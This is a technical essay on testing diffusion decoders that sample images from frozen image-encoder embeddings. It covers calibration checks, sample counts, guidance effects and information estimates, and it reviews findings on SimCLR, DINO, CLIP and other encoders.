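Faint patterns that a viewer would never notice can change an encoder's output a great deal, and a decoder might come to rely on them. Its samples would then pass re-encoding while showing something other than what the encoder normally responds to. Such patterns often depend on the particular network, so Neukirch and colleagues had each of their three classifiers evaluate the images generated from the others' features. The table gives the share of images for which the evaluating network's top prediction matched its top prediction for the original.

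| Images generated from | Evaluated by ResNet-50 | Evaluated by ConvNeXt | Evaluated by SwinV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 features | 63% | 60% | 65% |
| ConvNeXt features | 72% | 76% | 80% |
| SwinV2 features | 77% | 79% | 81% |

The results depend much more on which features produced the images than on which network evaluated them, so the matches are unlikely to come from patterns that only one network responds to. However, all three networks learned to classify ImageNet and may share some weaknesses. The table also covers only the predicted class. For finer properties, disagreement between encoders can be a good sign. If one encoder discards colour, its samples should vary in colour, and an encoder that records colour should give them different embeddings.

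In the same table, ResNet-50's prediction matched more often on images generated from SwinV2's features (77%) than on images generated from its own (63%). Samples on ResNet-50's level set would match every time, so the ResNet-50 decoder often misses the level set even when it is given the whole grid.

Bordes and colleagues searched for copied training photographs by comparing the photographs' embeddings with those of samples from two DINO decoders, one for the backbone and one for the projector. A copy has practically the same embedding as its source, so the search would have found any copies among these samples. But a decoder that copies nothing can still lack variety if it generates almost the same new picture every time.

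### The original as one more sample

Usually only one available photograph has a given embedding, which is too few to compare the decoder's samples with the true distribution p(x|h). But we can test the decoder over many embeddings at once.

If a photograph x* comes from the same source as the decoder's training images but was not used in training, then given only its embedding h, it is by definition a random draw from p(x|h). If the decoder samples exactly from p(x|h), its samples x₁, …, x_n are further independent draws from the same distribution. Someone shown all n + 1 images in random order would then have only a 1 in n + 1 chance of picking out the original.

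This leads to a test for any attribute, such as a grass background. Let q(h) be the share of samples with grass that the decoder would produce from h if it ran forever. For an exact decoder,

P(x* shows grass | h) = q(h).

Since this is true of every embedding, it is also true on average over all the embeddings with the same share:

P(x* shows grass | q(h) = 0.8) = 0.8.

Of the photographs for which 80% of the samples show grass, about 80% should show grass themselves. A decoder is calibrated for grass if these two percentages approximately match at every value from 0 to 100%.

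Suppose 200 held-out photographs fall into the 80% group. About 160 of the originals should show grass, though the count would usually vary between 149 and 171 by chance. If only 120 do, the decoder is overconfident: its samples agree with each other more than the embedding justifies, and the analyst will count too many attributes as encoded. If 190 do, the decoder is underconfident, and the analyst may count grass as partly discarded even though the embedding nearly determines whether it is present.

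With few samples per photograph, even an exact decoder can look overconfident, because the observed share is a rough estimate of q(h). If the true shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then when four out of five samples show grass, the original shows it 71% of the time, not 80%. Counting the original along with the samples avoids the problem. If m of the n + 1 images show grass, the original is one of those m with probability m/(n + 1), however small n is.

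The photographs have to be held out, because a decoder that had memorised its training photographs would pass the test on them without having learned anything about the level sets.

A decoder can also pass a calibration check while ignoring information in the embedding. In the fruit example, a decoder that misses the faint signal for the stem's direction draws half of its stems pointing left. Half of the stems in the original photographs also point left, so the decoder is calibrated. The analyst can find the error by splitting the photographs according to something computed from the embedding, such as a probe's prediction of the stem's direction. Among the photographs whose embeddings the probe classifies as "left", every original stem points left, but only half of the sampled stems do.

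### Tests that statisticians already use

Statisticians developed this kind of test to check software for Bayesian inference. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, draw a value of an unknown quantity from its prior distribution, simulate data from that value, and have the software generate L samples of the quantity given the data. For an embedding decoder, a held-out photograph replaces the unknown quantity and its embedding replaces the data. The analyst measures a property of every image, such as average brightness, and counts how many of the L samples have a lower value than the original. If the decoder is exact, every count from 0 to L is equally likely.

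A histogram of these counts over many photographs also shows what kind of error the decoder makes. If its samples are too much alike, the original is often darker or brighter than all of them, and the histogram has peaks at both ends. If the samples vary too much, the original tends to fall in the middle. If they are generally too dark or too bright, the histogram is higher at one end.

Talts and colleagues also show how the test can mislead. They drew the true values from a distribution ten times as wide as the one their statistical model assumed. The histogram peaked at both ends, as they expected it to even if the computation was exact. A perfect decoder for ImageNet would look overconfident in the same way if the held-out photographs came from a more varied collection than ImageNet.

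The test doesn't establish anything about a single embedding. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) notes that Bayesian inference is in general calibrated only on average over the prior, and that a single true value has a 5% chance of falling outside a correct 95% interval. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) adapts the test to check inference for one observed dataset and demonstrates it on three statistical models, none of which is an image decoder.

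Each histogram also covers only one measurement, and *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) argues that the choice of measurement determines which errors the test is sensitive to. For example, a decoder that is calibrated for brightness may still be badly wrong about collars.

*Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (Lemos, Coogan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test for whole images called TARP (Tests of Accuracy with Random Points). For each held-out photograph, the analyst picks a reference image and calculates what fraction of the samples are closer to it than the original is. Over many photographs, an exact decoder gives fractions spread evenly between 0 and 1. Lemos and colleagues prove that if this is true for every way of choosing the reference from the data, the sampler must be exact. Their proof assumes continuous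 probability densities. A distribution on the level set of a deterministic encoder has no density in pixel space, so passing the test would be good evidence that an embedding decoder is exact, but not proof.

One test of TARP used simulated 16-by-16-pixel pictures of galaxies, which a program had to reconstruct from images distorted by the gravity of another galaxy. With 500 simulated observations and 1,000 samples for each, an exact sampler passed, and TARP detected the slight bias of an approximate diffusion sampler. In a simpler example, a sampler that ignored the data passed when the reference points were independent of the data and failed when they depended on it. For an embedding decoder, the reference point could be the training photograph whose embedding is nearest to h.

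Errors can still cancel out. Remy, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss*, point out that too much spread for some measurements can offset too little for others. They therefore calculate the error separately for each of many rules for choosing reference points before averaging. The grass test has the same weakness, since a decoder could be overconfident about dogs and underconfident about chairs, so the test is worth repeating within classes.

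Tests of single attributes are probably more useful than TARP for reading invariances. If a decoder's images are slightly smoother than real photographs, TARP may reject the decoder even though grass and red collars appear in the right proportions, and that smoothness is acceptable to an analyst who wants to know about grass.

### Results from other image diffusion models

No one appears to have published a calibration test of a decoder for a frozen encoder's embeddings. The closest evidence comes from inverse problems, in which a model reconstructs an image from incomplete or noisy measurements, such as those from an MRI scanner. These measurements take the place of the embedding.

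Even for inverse problems, researchers do not yet routinely test whether diffusion samples follow the right distribution. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, note that existing benchmarks mostly measure reconstruction accuracy and overlook the distribution of the samples. Zach, Haouchat and Unser (2025), in *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms*, warn that common image-quality scores, including the Fréchet inception distance, are poorly suited to testing that distribution. They built artificial signals for which another algorithm can draw reference samples from the correct distribution. Researchers could do something similar for embeddings, using synthetic pictures in which they control how often each attribute occurs.

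Good reconstructions don't guarantee the right amount of variation among samples. *Separating Intrinsic Ambiguity from Estimation Uncertainty in Deep Generative Models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which diffusion methods with comparable reconstruction quality differed qualitatively in how much their samples varied. Similarly, an embedding decoder with a high re-encoding score may still produce samples that vary too much or too little.

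Researchers who have tested calibration have often found overconfidence. Remy and colleagues tried several additions to the training loss on three imaging problems. Only their own TARP-based addition calibrated the models on all three, and two established alternatives left them overconfident on most. *The information content of optical intensity interferometry* (2026) reports TARP results for images reconstructed from astronomical measurements. The samples were underconfident where the reconstructions were poor and overconfident otherwise. They were roughly right about features strong enough to detect, but showed weaker ones too rarely. If embedding decoders err in the same way, they will leave small objects out of sample after sample, and an analyst will wrongly conclude that the encoder recorded their absence.

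Calibration also depends on how the decoder is run. *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions* (2026) reports that cutting a diffusion model's denoising steps from 1,000 to 100 raised the share of images that met a condition on red pixels from 31.5% to 46.0%, while the share that met a condition on brightness stayed at 21.8%. A decoder that passes the test at 1,000 steps may therefore fail it at 100 for some attributes but not others.

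These results don't transfer directly to embedding decoders, so someone would have to run the test on them. Computing time is not much of an obstacle. Neukirch and colleagues generated 10,000 images in about 12 hours on one GPU. In less time, the same set-up could produce nine samples for each of 1,000 held-out photographs, enough for a histogram with ten bars and about 100 photographs in each.

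## Drawing samples and measuring what varies

Even with a calibrated decoder, an analyst can misread the encoder's invariances by drawing too few samples or using sampler settings that change how much the samples vary. Bordes and colleagues compared a few samples at a time by eye. With counts and scores, an analyst can state how certain such a reading is.

### How many samples a verdict needs

Suppose a photograph shows a dog with a red collar, and so do all n samples drawn from its embedding. Let p be the share of samples that would show something else if the decoder ran forever. The chance that n independent samples all show a red collar is (1 − p)^n. If a value of p makes this chance smaller than 5%, the result is strong evidence against that value. The 95% upper bound on p is therefore

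p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Samples, all with a red collar | Upper bound on the share without one |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Bordes and colleagues show three samples per embedding in the figure where they test whether encoders respond to changes in scale, position and colour. They show seven in their main comparison of backbones and projectors, and nine in a larger comparison in the appendix. Three samples can all match on an attribute even if the decoder changes it more than half the time.

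Some attributes will also match by chance. If the embedding carries no information about an attribute that half of all images have, three samples all agree one time in four, and seven samples one time in 64. An analyst who checks three samples for 20 unrelated attributes of this kind should expect five of them to look encoded. For an attribute that 90% of images have, three samples agree 73% of the time and seven still agree 48% of the time. It helps to choose the attributes before looking at the samples.

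A single exception shows that the decoder doesn't always produce a red collar, but it gives only a very rough estimate of how often the collar changes. If one sample in seven has a different collar, the 95% confidence interval for p, the probability that a sample differs, runs from 0.4% to 58%.

Fewer samples per embedding are enough if the question is about the encoder in general. With three samples from each of 20 photographs, if the attribute matches the original in all 60, the upper bound on how often it changes, averaged over the photographs, is 5%. For any one of those photographs, though, the attribute could still change in half of the samples, since all three would then match the original one time in eight.

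### Starting noise and the sampler

Samples from the same embedding differ only because the sampler uses random numbers. A deterministic sampler uses them only for the starting noise, while a stochastic sampler also adds fresh noise at each step. Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, note that both processes have the same distribution of pictures at every noise level. With an exact network and small enough steps, both therefore sample from p(x|h).

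Large steps can change the variety of the samples a lot. In a text-to-image test with strong guidance, Jin and colleagues measured a diversity score of 0.87 when the sampler ran the network 5 times per image, 1.08 for 10 runs and 1.20 for 20. A comparison of two encoders should therefore use the same sampler and number of steps for both.

Every sample needs its own starting noise, because diffusion models tend to settle the overall layout early and the details late. If an analyst saves time by finishing one partly denoised image in many different ways, the results will probably all share a layout, and the analyst may wrongly attribute it to the embedding. Shared noise is useful, however, for comparing two embeddings. Neukirch and colleagues used it to compare images from an original feature map with images from an altered one.

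Under some conditions, the starting noise has little effect on the image. In *Initialization is Half the Battle*, Li, Liu and Kawaguchi (2026) drew ten starting noises for each of 1,000 text prompts and measured how much the prompt changed the model's first estimate of the finished image. Prompts that changed the estimate more produced less varied images (rank correlation −0.4). Each data point is an average over the ten noises for one prompt, so the correlation may reflect differences between prompts more than differences between noises.

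They then developed a method that makes the images more varied by moving the starting noise towards regions where the prompt has less influence. Dehayem Kenfouo, Zweig and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Diverse Sampling through Pullback Directions*, pursue the same aim by slightly changing the condition for each sample. These methods are useful for offering a choice of pictures but unsuitable for reading invariances, because moving the starting noise changes how often each possibility appears, and changing the condition mixes in images with other embeddings.

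### How guidance changes variety

Classifier-free guidance combines the noise estimate that uses the embedding with one that doesn't:

ε̂ = (1 − w) · ε_θ(x_t, t) + w · ε_θ(x_t, t, h).

At w = 1 there is no guidance, and larger values exaggerate the effect of h. Some papers, including *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026), use 0 for no guidance instead. That paper describes guidance as roughly sampling from a sharpened distribution that favours the most common kinds of image and suppresses the rare ones.

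The sharpened distribution is proportional to p(x) · p(h|x)^w. For a deterministic encoder, p(h|x) is 1 for images in the level set and 0 for all others, so raising it to a power changes nothing. Guidance would therefore be harmless if the sampler drew from this distribution, but the sampler applies the formula at every noise level, and a noisy image only partly determines the embedding. Jin and colleagues point out that the guided estimate no longer corresponds to any valid probabilistic model.

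The effect can be worked out exactly in a simple case. Suppose the brightness of images follows a bell curve, with variance 1 over all images and variance v among the images with embedding h. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise added to the picture, and let D be the difference in brightness between two samples. Under the deterministic sampler, D changes with σ according to

d ln D / dσ = σ · [ w/(v + σ²) + (1 − w)/(1 + σ²) ].

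Integrating from a very high noise level down to zero gives the samples a final variance of v^w. Without guidance (w = 1), the variance is v, the correct value. Since v is less than 1, any w above 1 makes the samples too similar.

Jin and colleagues analyse a more general case in which the images that fit a condition form several clusters, such as dogs on grass and dogs on snow. In their model, early guidance pulls samples towards the average of the clusters, so fewer reach the smaller clusters. Late guidance draws samples within a cluster closer together. Rare backgrounds would therefore disappear first, and differences in texture would shrink later.

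Their experiments with text prompts partly agree. For a prompt about a clean bathroom, strong early guidance gave mostly rooms with large windows and cool colours, while weak early guidance gave more varied rooms. They also slightly disturbed half-finished pictures and let the sampler continue. The results differed by a mean squared error of 0.0025 with strong late guidance and 0.0103 with weak guidance throughout.

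Over many prompts, however, the diversity score barely changed as the guidance scale rose: 1.07 at w = 3, 1.10 at 5, 1.11 at 7 and 1.08 at 9. The colours became much more saturated over the same range, and distorted images may differ in ways that raise the score. At w = 9, a schedule with weaker guidance in the early and late steps scored 1.22, so constant strong guidance seems to reduce variety. The comparison includes no unguided samples, so it doesn't show how much variety guidance removes in total.

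### Why FeatInv's settings distort a comparison

Neukirch and colleagues chose the guidance scale that gave the best Fréchet inception distance between reconstructions and original photographs. They used a scale of 8 for the decoders that received the averaged vector and 1.75 for those that received the whole grid. The scales differ so much because, as their supplement shows, stronger guidance oversaturated the colours and distorted shapes with the grid, while the decoder needed strong guidance to produce natural-looking images from the averaged vector.

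Tuning on this score does not account for variation among samples of the same embedding. They calculated the score from one reconstruction per photograph, so a decoder could score well even if it always returned the same image for a given embedding, as long as different embeddings gave different images.

The formula v^w shows that using different guidance scales can reverse a comparison. Suppose brightness has a variance of 0.5 given the averaged vector and 0.2 given the grid. A guidance scale of 8 would reduce the first to 0.004, and a scale of 1.75 would reduce the second to 0.06. The averaged vector constrains brightness less, yet its samples would have a fifteenth of the variance of the grid's samples. An analyst would wrongly conclude that the averaged vector preserves brightness better than the grid.

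These numbers don't apply directly to FeatInv. Its supplement calls the setting text guidance, so it probably strengthens the text prompt that FeatInv always uses. But a stronger prompt could also make the samples more alike, and by different amounts at scales of 8 and 1.75. Using a scale of 1 for both decoders would make the comparison fair in principle, but the averaged-vector decoder would then return unnatural images. It needs better training before anyone can compare the variety of its samples with the grid decoder's.

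Nash and colleagues raised a similar objection to an earlier GAN that also generated images from a classifier's features. Its loss included a term that rewarded varied samples, and they saw no principled way to choose the term's weight so that the samples would vary by the right amount. Guidance strength is the same kind of free parameter in a diffusion decoder.

### Scoring one attribute at a time

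Comparing encoders requires a number for each attribute. One option is the share of the attribute's variance that the embedding fixes:

R = 1 − E[Var(a|h)] / Var(a).

Here Var(a) is the variance of attribute a over all images, and E[Var(a|h)] is its variance among samples from one embedding, averaged over embeddings. The squared difference between two independent draws is, on average, twice their variance. For a yes-or-no attribute, this gives R a simple meaning:

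R = 1 − (how often two samples from the same embedding differ) / (how often two samples from randomly chosen embeddings differ).

R is 1 if samples from the same embedding always agree, and 0 if they disagree as often as samples from unrelated embeddings.

Suppose half of all images show grass, and at a typical embedding 14 of 16 samples do. At other embeddings only about 2 of 16 do, since the overall share is one half. The variance at each embedding is 0.875 × 0.125 = 0.109, and the variance over all images is 0.25, so R is about 0.56. The embedding leaves about 44% of the variance unexplained, even though 14 of 16 samples agree.

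Small samples make R look too high, because n samples vary less around their own average than around the true one. Multiplying the measured variance by n/(n − 1) corrects this on average and lowers R in the illustration to 0.53. The correction matters much more with three samples, where an attribute that the embedding carries no information about would otherwise get an average R of 0.33. Two samples per photograph are enough for the corrected estimate, so an analyst can spread the same computing time over many photographs.

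R doesn't show whether the encoder computes the attribute. In the earlier fruit example, R is 0.81 for colour, although the encoder ignores colour. R also depends on the collection of images. Restricting the collection to photographs of dogs changes Var(a), so R can change even if the encoder stays the same.

Variance is awkward for attributes with many unordered values, such as the colour of a collar. *GRADE* (2024), a method for scoring text-to-image models, uses normalised entropy instead, which is 0 if every image has the same value and 1 if all values are equally common. For embeddings, the corresponding score is

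1 − E[H(a|h)] / H(a),

where H is entropy. This is the share of the uncertainty about the attribute that the embedding removes. It is 0.46 in the grass illustration.

### Errors in reading the attributes

People can label a few hundred samples by hand, but larger studies need a program to do it. *GRADE* has GPT-4o answer questions about each picture, such as what shape a cake is. To check the answers, it showed human workers 1,000 images from 12 models and another 1,800 cake images from three models.

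Even a good classifier can make a constant attribute appear to vary. Suppose a classifier is wrong about grass 5% of the time, independently for each image. If all 16 samples show grass, there is a 56% chance that it mislabels at least one.

If the classifier makes errors at the same rate e in both directions and half of all images have the attribute, the measured score is

R_measured = (1 − 2e)² · R.

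If the classifier's error rate e is 5%, a perfectly encoded attribute scores 0.81. Dividing by (1 − 2e)² corrects the score, provided the analyst has measured e on generated images, since a classifier trained on photographs may do worse on them.

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, found considerable errors of this kind in measurements of how often generated images show people of each gender, even with highly accurate classifiers. For images from StyleGAN2, a GAN, they reduced the measurement error from 4.98% to 0.62% by using a statistical model of the classifier's mistakes.

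Errors that repeat across samples are harder to correct. A classifier may have learned to report a leash whenever it detects a dog outdoors. If every sample shows a dog outdoors, it reports a leash every time, and the embedding appears to encode the leash even if half the samples have none. Labelling some of the samples by hand would expose this error, which would not show up in a single overall error rate.

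### Distances between whole images

Attribute scores cover only the attributes someone thought to list. An alternative is to run all the samples through a separate image network and measure how far apart their features are.

Dehayem Kenfouo and colleagues applied several such measures to sets of five images. One was the Vendi score, the effective number of different images in a set, which here ranges from 1 to 5. Images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from a caption had a Vendi score of 4.68, and the average similarity between their DINO embeddings was 0.59. When the model filled in only a missing part of an existing picture, the Vendi score fell to 1.17 and the similarity rose to 0.89. An embedding that determines most of a picture should similarly give a low Vendi score and a high similarity.

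These numbers need a baseline because each feature network has its own scale. The analyst can use the same baseline as for R, dividing the average distance between samples from the same embedding by the average distance between samples from different embeddings.

The measurement can also be circular, depending on the feature network. If the encoder under study is DINO, samples that match the embedding have nearly the same DINO features by construction, so the distance between them in DINO's feature space would be close to zero even if they differed in every way that DINO ignores. A different network avoids the circularity, but it has its own invariances and may miss some of the variation. A distance also doesn't identify what has changed. *GRADE* found that its attribute scores contrasted sharply with existing feature-based measures, so one kind of score can't replace the other.

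### How much information the embedding holds

Nash and colleagues estimated the mutual information between an image and its embedding, which is the image's entropy minus the entropy that remains once the embedding is known:

I(x; h) = H(x) − H(x|h).

Their decoder assigns a probability p_θ(x|h) to any image. Its average negative log-probability on held-out images splits into two parts:

−E[log p_θ(x|h)] = −E[log p(x|h)] + E[log p(x|h) − log p_θ(x|h)]
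= H(x|h) + E_h[KL(p(x|h) ‖ p_θ(x|h))].

The first part is the true uncertainty that the encoder leaves. The second is the extra uncertainty that comes from the decoder's errors, and it can't be negative. Leaving it out gives a lower bound on the information:

I(x; h) ≥ H(x) + E[log p_θ(x|h)].

The calculation treats pixel values as whole numbers. With continuous pixels and a deterministic encoder, the information would normally be infinite. Nash and colleagues didn't estimate H(x), because it is the same for every layer and cancels when they compare layers. The KL term cancels only if the decoders for the two layers are equally good.

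In their classifiers, the bound fell by far the most between the first and second convolutional layers. But the visible variety of the samples seemed to increase most between the second convolutional layer and the fully connected layer after it. They suggest that people underestimate how much information fine pixel detail contains.

For example, a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. An encoder that discarded the last binary digit of every value could lose up to 3,072 bits without any viewer noticing. If it instead discarded which of 16 places an object was in, it would lose at most 4 bits, but the object would visibly move from sample to sample.

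The decoders may also have contributed to the mismatch. For the house-number and CIFAR-10 photographs, the first-layer decoder randomly switched off 10% of its units during training, while the others switched off 50%. The decoders on either side of the largest drop therefore differed in this rate as well as in their input. On CIFAR-10, samples from the fully connected layer were also farther from the target embedding, on average, than the nearest training image (0.74 against 0.53). Some of the variety that viewers saw at that layer came from samples that did not closely match the target embedding.

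In a second experiment, Nash and colleagues used handwritten digits that had been shifted, rotated and stretched on a larger canvas. They compared a convolutional network with one that also took the maximum of each feature over all positions. This pooling lowered the bound by about 4.5 nats (6.4 bits), the information needed to pick one of roughly 90 equally likely positions. The digit's position varied across the pooled network's samples but stayed fixed across those of the unpooled network. It also stayed fixed for a third network, without convolutions, even though that network's bound was 11 nats lower than the pooled network's. A higher bound therefore doesn't mean that an embedding preserves any particular attribute better.

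### Estimates from diffusion models

A diffusion decoder doesn't directly give the probability of an image, but its errors in removing noise contain equivalent information. Let z = √γ · x + ε be a noisy picture, where γ is the ratio of signal to noise, and let mmse(γ) be the smallest achievable mean squared error in recovering x from z. The I-MMSE relation, which *Information-Theoretic Proofs for Diffusion Sampling* (2025) uses to analyse samplers, connects this error to information:

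d I(x; z) / dγ = ½ · mmse(γ).

*ItDPDM* (2025) gives the corresponding formula for one image, in which its negative log-probability is half its denoising error integrated over all values of γ. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *MMG*, estimate the information between two quantities by comparing the errors with and without the condition. For an image and its embedding, the formula is

I(x; h) = ½ ∫ [mmse(γ) − mmse(γ|h)] dγ.

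The more an embedding helps to remove noise, the more information it holds. Yu and colleagues report that their method passes self-consistency tests and outperforms earlier estimators, including others based on diffusion models.

To apply the formula to an embedding decoder, an analyst could train a second model without the embedding, or train one model to work both with and without it. The integral has to stop at a finite γ because the total is infinite for continuous pixels. The truncated integral measures how much information the embedding gives about a slightly noisy version of the picture.

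This estimate can err in either direction, unlike the bound by Nash and colleagues. Errors in the decoder that uses the embedding make the estimate too low, and errors in the unconditional model make it too high. Comparing two encoders with the same unconditional model cancels that model's errors, but differences between the two decoders' errors remain.

The noise levels also help with the mismatch between information and visual impression. When γ is small, noise hides everything but the broad layout, so an embedding reduces the error mainly through the layout information it carries. When γ is large, only fine detail is still uncertain. An analyst can therefore separate the few bits about an object's position from the thousands about pixel detail by plotting the gap against γ instead of reporting only the total.

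## What the samples showed about SimCLR, DINO and other encoders

Bordes and colleagues used RCDM mostly on ResNet-50 encoders trained with self-supervised methods current in 2021 (SimCLR, DINO, SwAV, Barlow Twins and VICReg), along with a ResNet-50 trained on class labels. A few samples can be enough to show that an encoder responds to a change in the picture, so some of their conclusions are well supported despite the small number of samples. Their conclusions about what encoders ignore rest on weaker evidence.

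### Backbones and projectors

The main comparison starts from one photograph of an animal and shows seven samples from each of eight decoders, one for the backbone and one for the projector of each of four self-supervised encoders. The backbone samples differed little, and even the animal's pose and size stayed the same. The projector samples kept the general subject but varied much more. In a second comparison, with nine samples per decoder, some projector samples showed a different class of object, and DINO's backbone samples varied less than SimCLR's or VICReg's.

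The sample is small. Even if the pose matched in all 28 backbone samples of the main comparison, the 95% upper bound on how often it changes, averaged over the four decoders, would be 10%. This bound applies only to this photograph.

Classification accuracy was also lower with the projectors than with the backbones. Bordes and colleagues trained a linear probe, which predicts the ImageNet class from weighted sums of the embedding's numbers, on each of the eight outputs. On validation photographs, the probes reached between 69.1% and 74.8% accuracy with the backbones and between 61.2% and 64.9% with the projectors. For Barlow Twins, accuracy was 72.6% with the backbone and 62.9% with the projector.

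The direction of the difference in variety should not surprise anyone. A projector computes its output h_p from the backbone's output h_b and nothing else, so it can lose information but not add any. For any attribute a, this gives

E[Var(a|h_p)] ≥ E[Var(a|h_b)].

With exact decoders, the projector samples would therefore vary at least as much as the backbone samples, on average over photographs, for any encoder. The experiment showed that the difference is large and that it affects attributes like pose. The inequality also provides an easy check on the decoders. If an attribute varied more in the backbone samples than in the projector samples over many photographs, at least one of the two decoders would have to be wrong.

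Barlow Twins fits the general pattern less well. When Bordes and colleagues tested its response to altered photographs, they saw little difference between samples from its backbone and samples from its projector. Its projector outputs 8,192 numbers, four times as many as the backbone, while DINO's outputs only 256. Other projectors may therefore lose some information because their outputs are small, though one encoder is weak evidence for this. The linear probe's accuracy on Barlow Twins still fell by almost ten percentage points from backbone to projector. A diffusion decoder can use information in forms that a linear classifier cannot, so sample variety and probe accuracy need not change together.

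Samples from the encoder trained with labels varied more than those from self-supervised backbones and less than those from projectors. The encoder seemed to record little about the background or the style of the object. Some of the variation may come from its decoder, whose samples matched their embeddings less well in the ranking test described earlier.

### Altered photographs

Bordes and colleagues tested the common assumption that self-supervised backbones are invariant to the augmentations used in their training. They altered a photograph by shifting it vertically, zooming in or out, removing its colour or changing its colours. They then embedded each altered version and drew three samples from the decoders for DINO, SimCLR and the supervised encoder.

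The test is much better at showing that an encoder responds to a change in the image than at showing that it is invariant to one. The decoder receives only the embedding and random noise, so if the original photograph yields colour samples and its greyscale copy yields grey ones, the two embeddings must differ, and the encoder is not invariant to the loss of colour. This holds even if the decoder isn't calibrated. But if both versions yield similar samples, either the encoder is invariant or the decoder has failed to use a difference between the embeddings.

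Three samples can be enough to show that an embedding encodes an attribute if the attribute is rare. Suppose that 2% of the training photographs are greyscale. If the embedding carried no information about colour, an exact decoder would produce three grey samples in only one of every 125,000 sets of three. Three samples that all show a dog in the middle of the picture are much weaker evidence that the embedding encodes position, since photographers usually put the dog there anyway.

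For all three backbones, the samples reflected changes in the object's scale, in the background colours, and in whether the picture had colour. The paper's best-supported finding is therefore that the self-supervised backbones were not invariant to several of the augmentations used to train them.

The samples from the self-supervised backbones did not follow the vertical shift. This may have little to do with training, because the averaging at the end of a ResNet-50 already removes most of the effect of a shift.

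The projector results depended on the method. Samples from DINO's projector still matched the object's scale, but no longer matched the background colours or whether the photograph was grey. SimCLR's projector kept some information about the background. Barlow Twins' projector behaved much like its backbone but responded less to colour shifts. The paper's abstract describes projector embeddings as apparently invariant to the augmentations. That is too broad, because DINO trains on crops at different scales and its projector still recorded scale. Bordes and colleagues repeated the comparison of DINO's backbone and projector on pictures unlike those in ImageNet and saw the same pattern.

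The gap probably exists because the projector can remove colour, so the training objective doesn't force the backbone to do so.

Comparing a picture's embeddings before and after an alteration shows whether the embedding changed, without the need for a decoder. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) does this for rotation with newer encoders. The cosine similarity between the embeddings of a picture and its rotated copy fell as the rotation angle increased for every encoder, most steeply for DINOv2, while SigLIP's stayed relatively high. But a high similarity is hard to interpret, because an encoder may also give fairly similar embeddings to unrelated pictures. The similarity score also doesn't identify what has changed. A decoder can show whether samples from the rotated picture's embedding are rotated too, or whether the encoder has stopped recognising the object.

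### Changing how the encoder is trained

Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so an encoder can often match them without recognising anything in them. Colour augmentations block this shortcut. Bordes and colleagues trained a VICReg encoder with cropping as its only augmentation, and a linear probe on its embeddings classified 95% of the training photographs correctly but only about 20% of the validation photographs.

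They then trained a decoder on these embeddings to find out why. Its samples from a photograph of a guitar had the right colours but none of the guitar's shape. Bordes and colleagues say this confirms that an encoder trained without colour augmentations learns only colours and textures.

"Only" may be too strong. Guessing among the thousand ImageNet classes would give 0.1% accuracy, so the embeddings carried a good deal of information about the class, and it isn't obvious that colour and texture account for all of it. The samples also explain the low validation accuracy better than the high training accuracy. Comparing samples from training and validation photographs would help, since the encoder may treat pictures it was trained on differently.

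In another experiment, they took a VICReg encoder after 1, 5 and 50 epochs (passes over the training data) and trained a new decoder for each stage. They expected the encoder to learn simple features such as colour first and shapes later. After one epoch, the decoder turned the embedding of a parrot into images of vehicles in the parrot's colours. After five, the shapes were already better defined.

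This fits their expectation, but it doesn't show that the early embeddings lacked information about shape, because training can make information easier to extract without adding any. A decoder that turns a parrot into a van has clearly not recovered the parrot's shape. A probe trained to recognise shapes at each stage could test whether the embeddings contained that information.

### Classifier confidence and adversarial pictures

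Samples can also help explain a classifier's behaviour. If a classifier's probabilities were exact and the decoder sampled exactly from p(x|h), a photograph that the classifier rates 70% likely to be a terrier would yield terriers in 70% of its samples.

Bordes and colleagues informally compared diffusion samples with linear probes. They trained probes on backbone and projector embeddings and picked the validation photographs on which the probes were most and least confident. When the probes were most confident, the samples all belonged to the same class as the original photograph; when they were least confident, the samples seemed to belong to several classes. They conclude that one can predict a probe's uncertainty by looking at the samples.

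That is plausible, though they looked only at the two extremes of confidence. Photographs at the confident end are probably typical views of a common object, which would be easy for any decoder. A harder test would be to count the classes among samples at intermediate confidence, which would also show whether the decoder or the probe is overconfident.

They also decoded adversarial pictures, which contain small changes calculated to fool a classifier. They used the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel value by the same amount ε in whichever direction makes the wrong answer more likely. For the target class "lion" the altered picture is

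x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L_lion),

where L_lion is the classifier's loss when the correct answer is taken to be "lion".

With the supervised encoder, a change too small to notice made the classifier label a photograph of a dog as a lion, and the decoder generated lions. The attack had therefore changed the embedding into one from which the decoder also produces lions, not just moved it across the classifier's boundary. With SimCLR and SwAV, the samples remained dogs, sometimes of a different breed, until ε rose above 0.5 and the damage became visible.

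Bordes and colleagues infer that self-supervised encoders are more robust to such attacks. But the attack they used takes a single step, and attacks that take many smaller steps are usually much stronger. The supervised encoder and its classifier were also trained together, whereas the self-supervised encoders had a linear classifier added afterwards. The result is evidence about this attack on these systems, and a general claim would require testing stronger attacks on many photographs.

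### What unCLIP's samples suggested about CLIP

Ramesh and colleagues tested the unCLIP decoder on typographic attacks, in which text in a picture makes CLIP misclassify it. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of several captions, and a paper label reading "iPod" stuck to an apple can make it classify the apple as an iPod. In their example, the label lowered the probability of "Granny Smith" from 100% to 0.02% and raised that of "iPod" to 99.98%. The decoder still generated apples with high probability and never generated an iPod.

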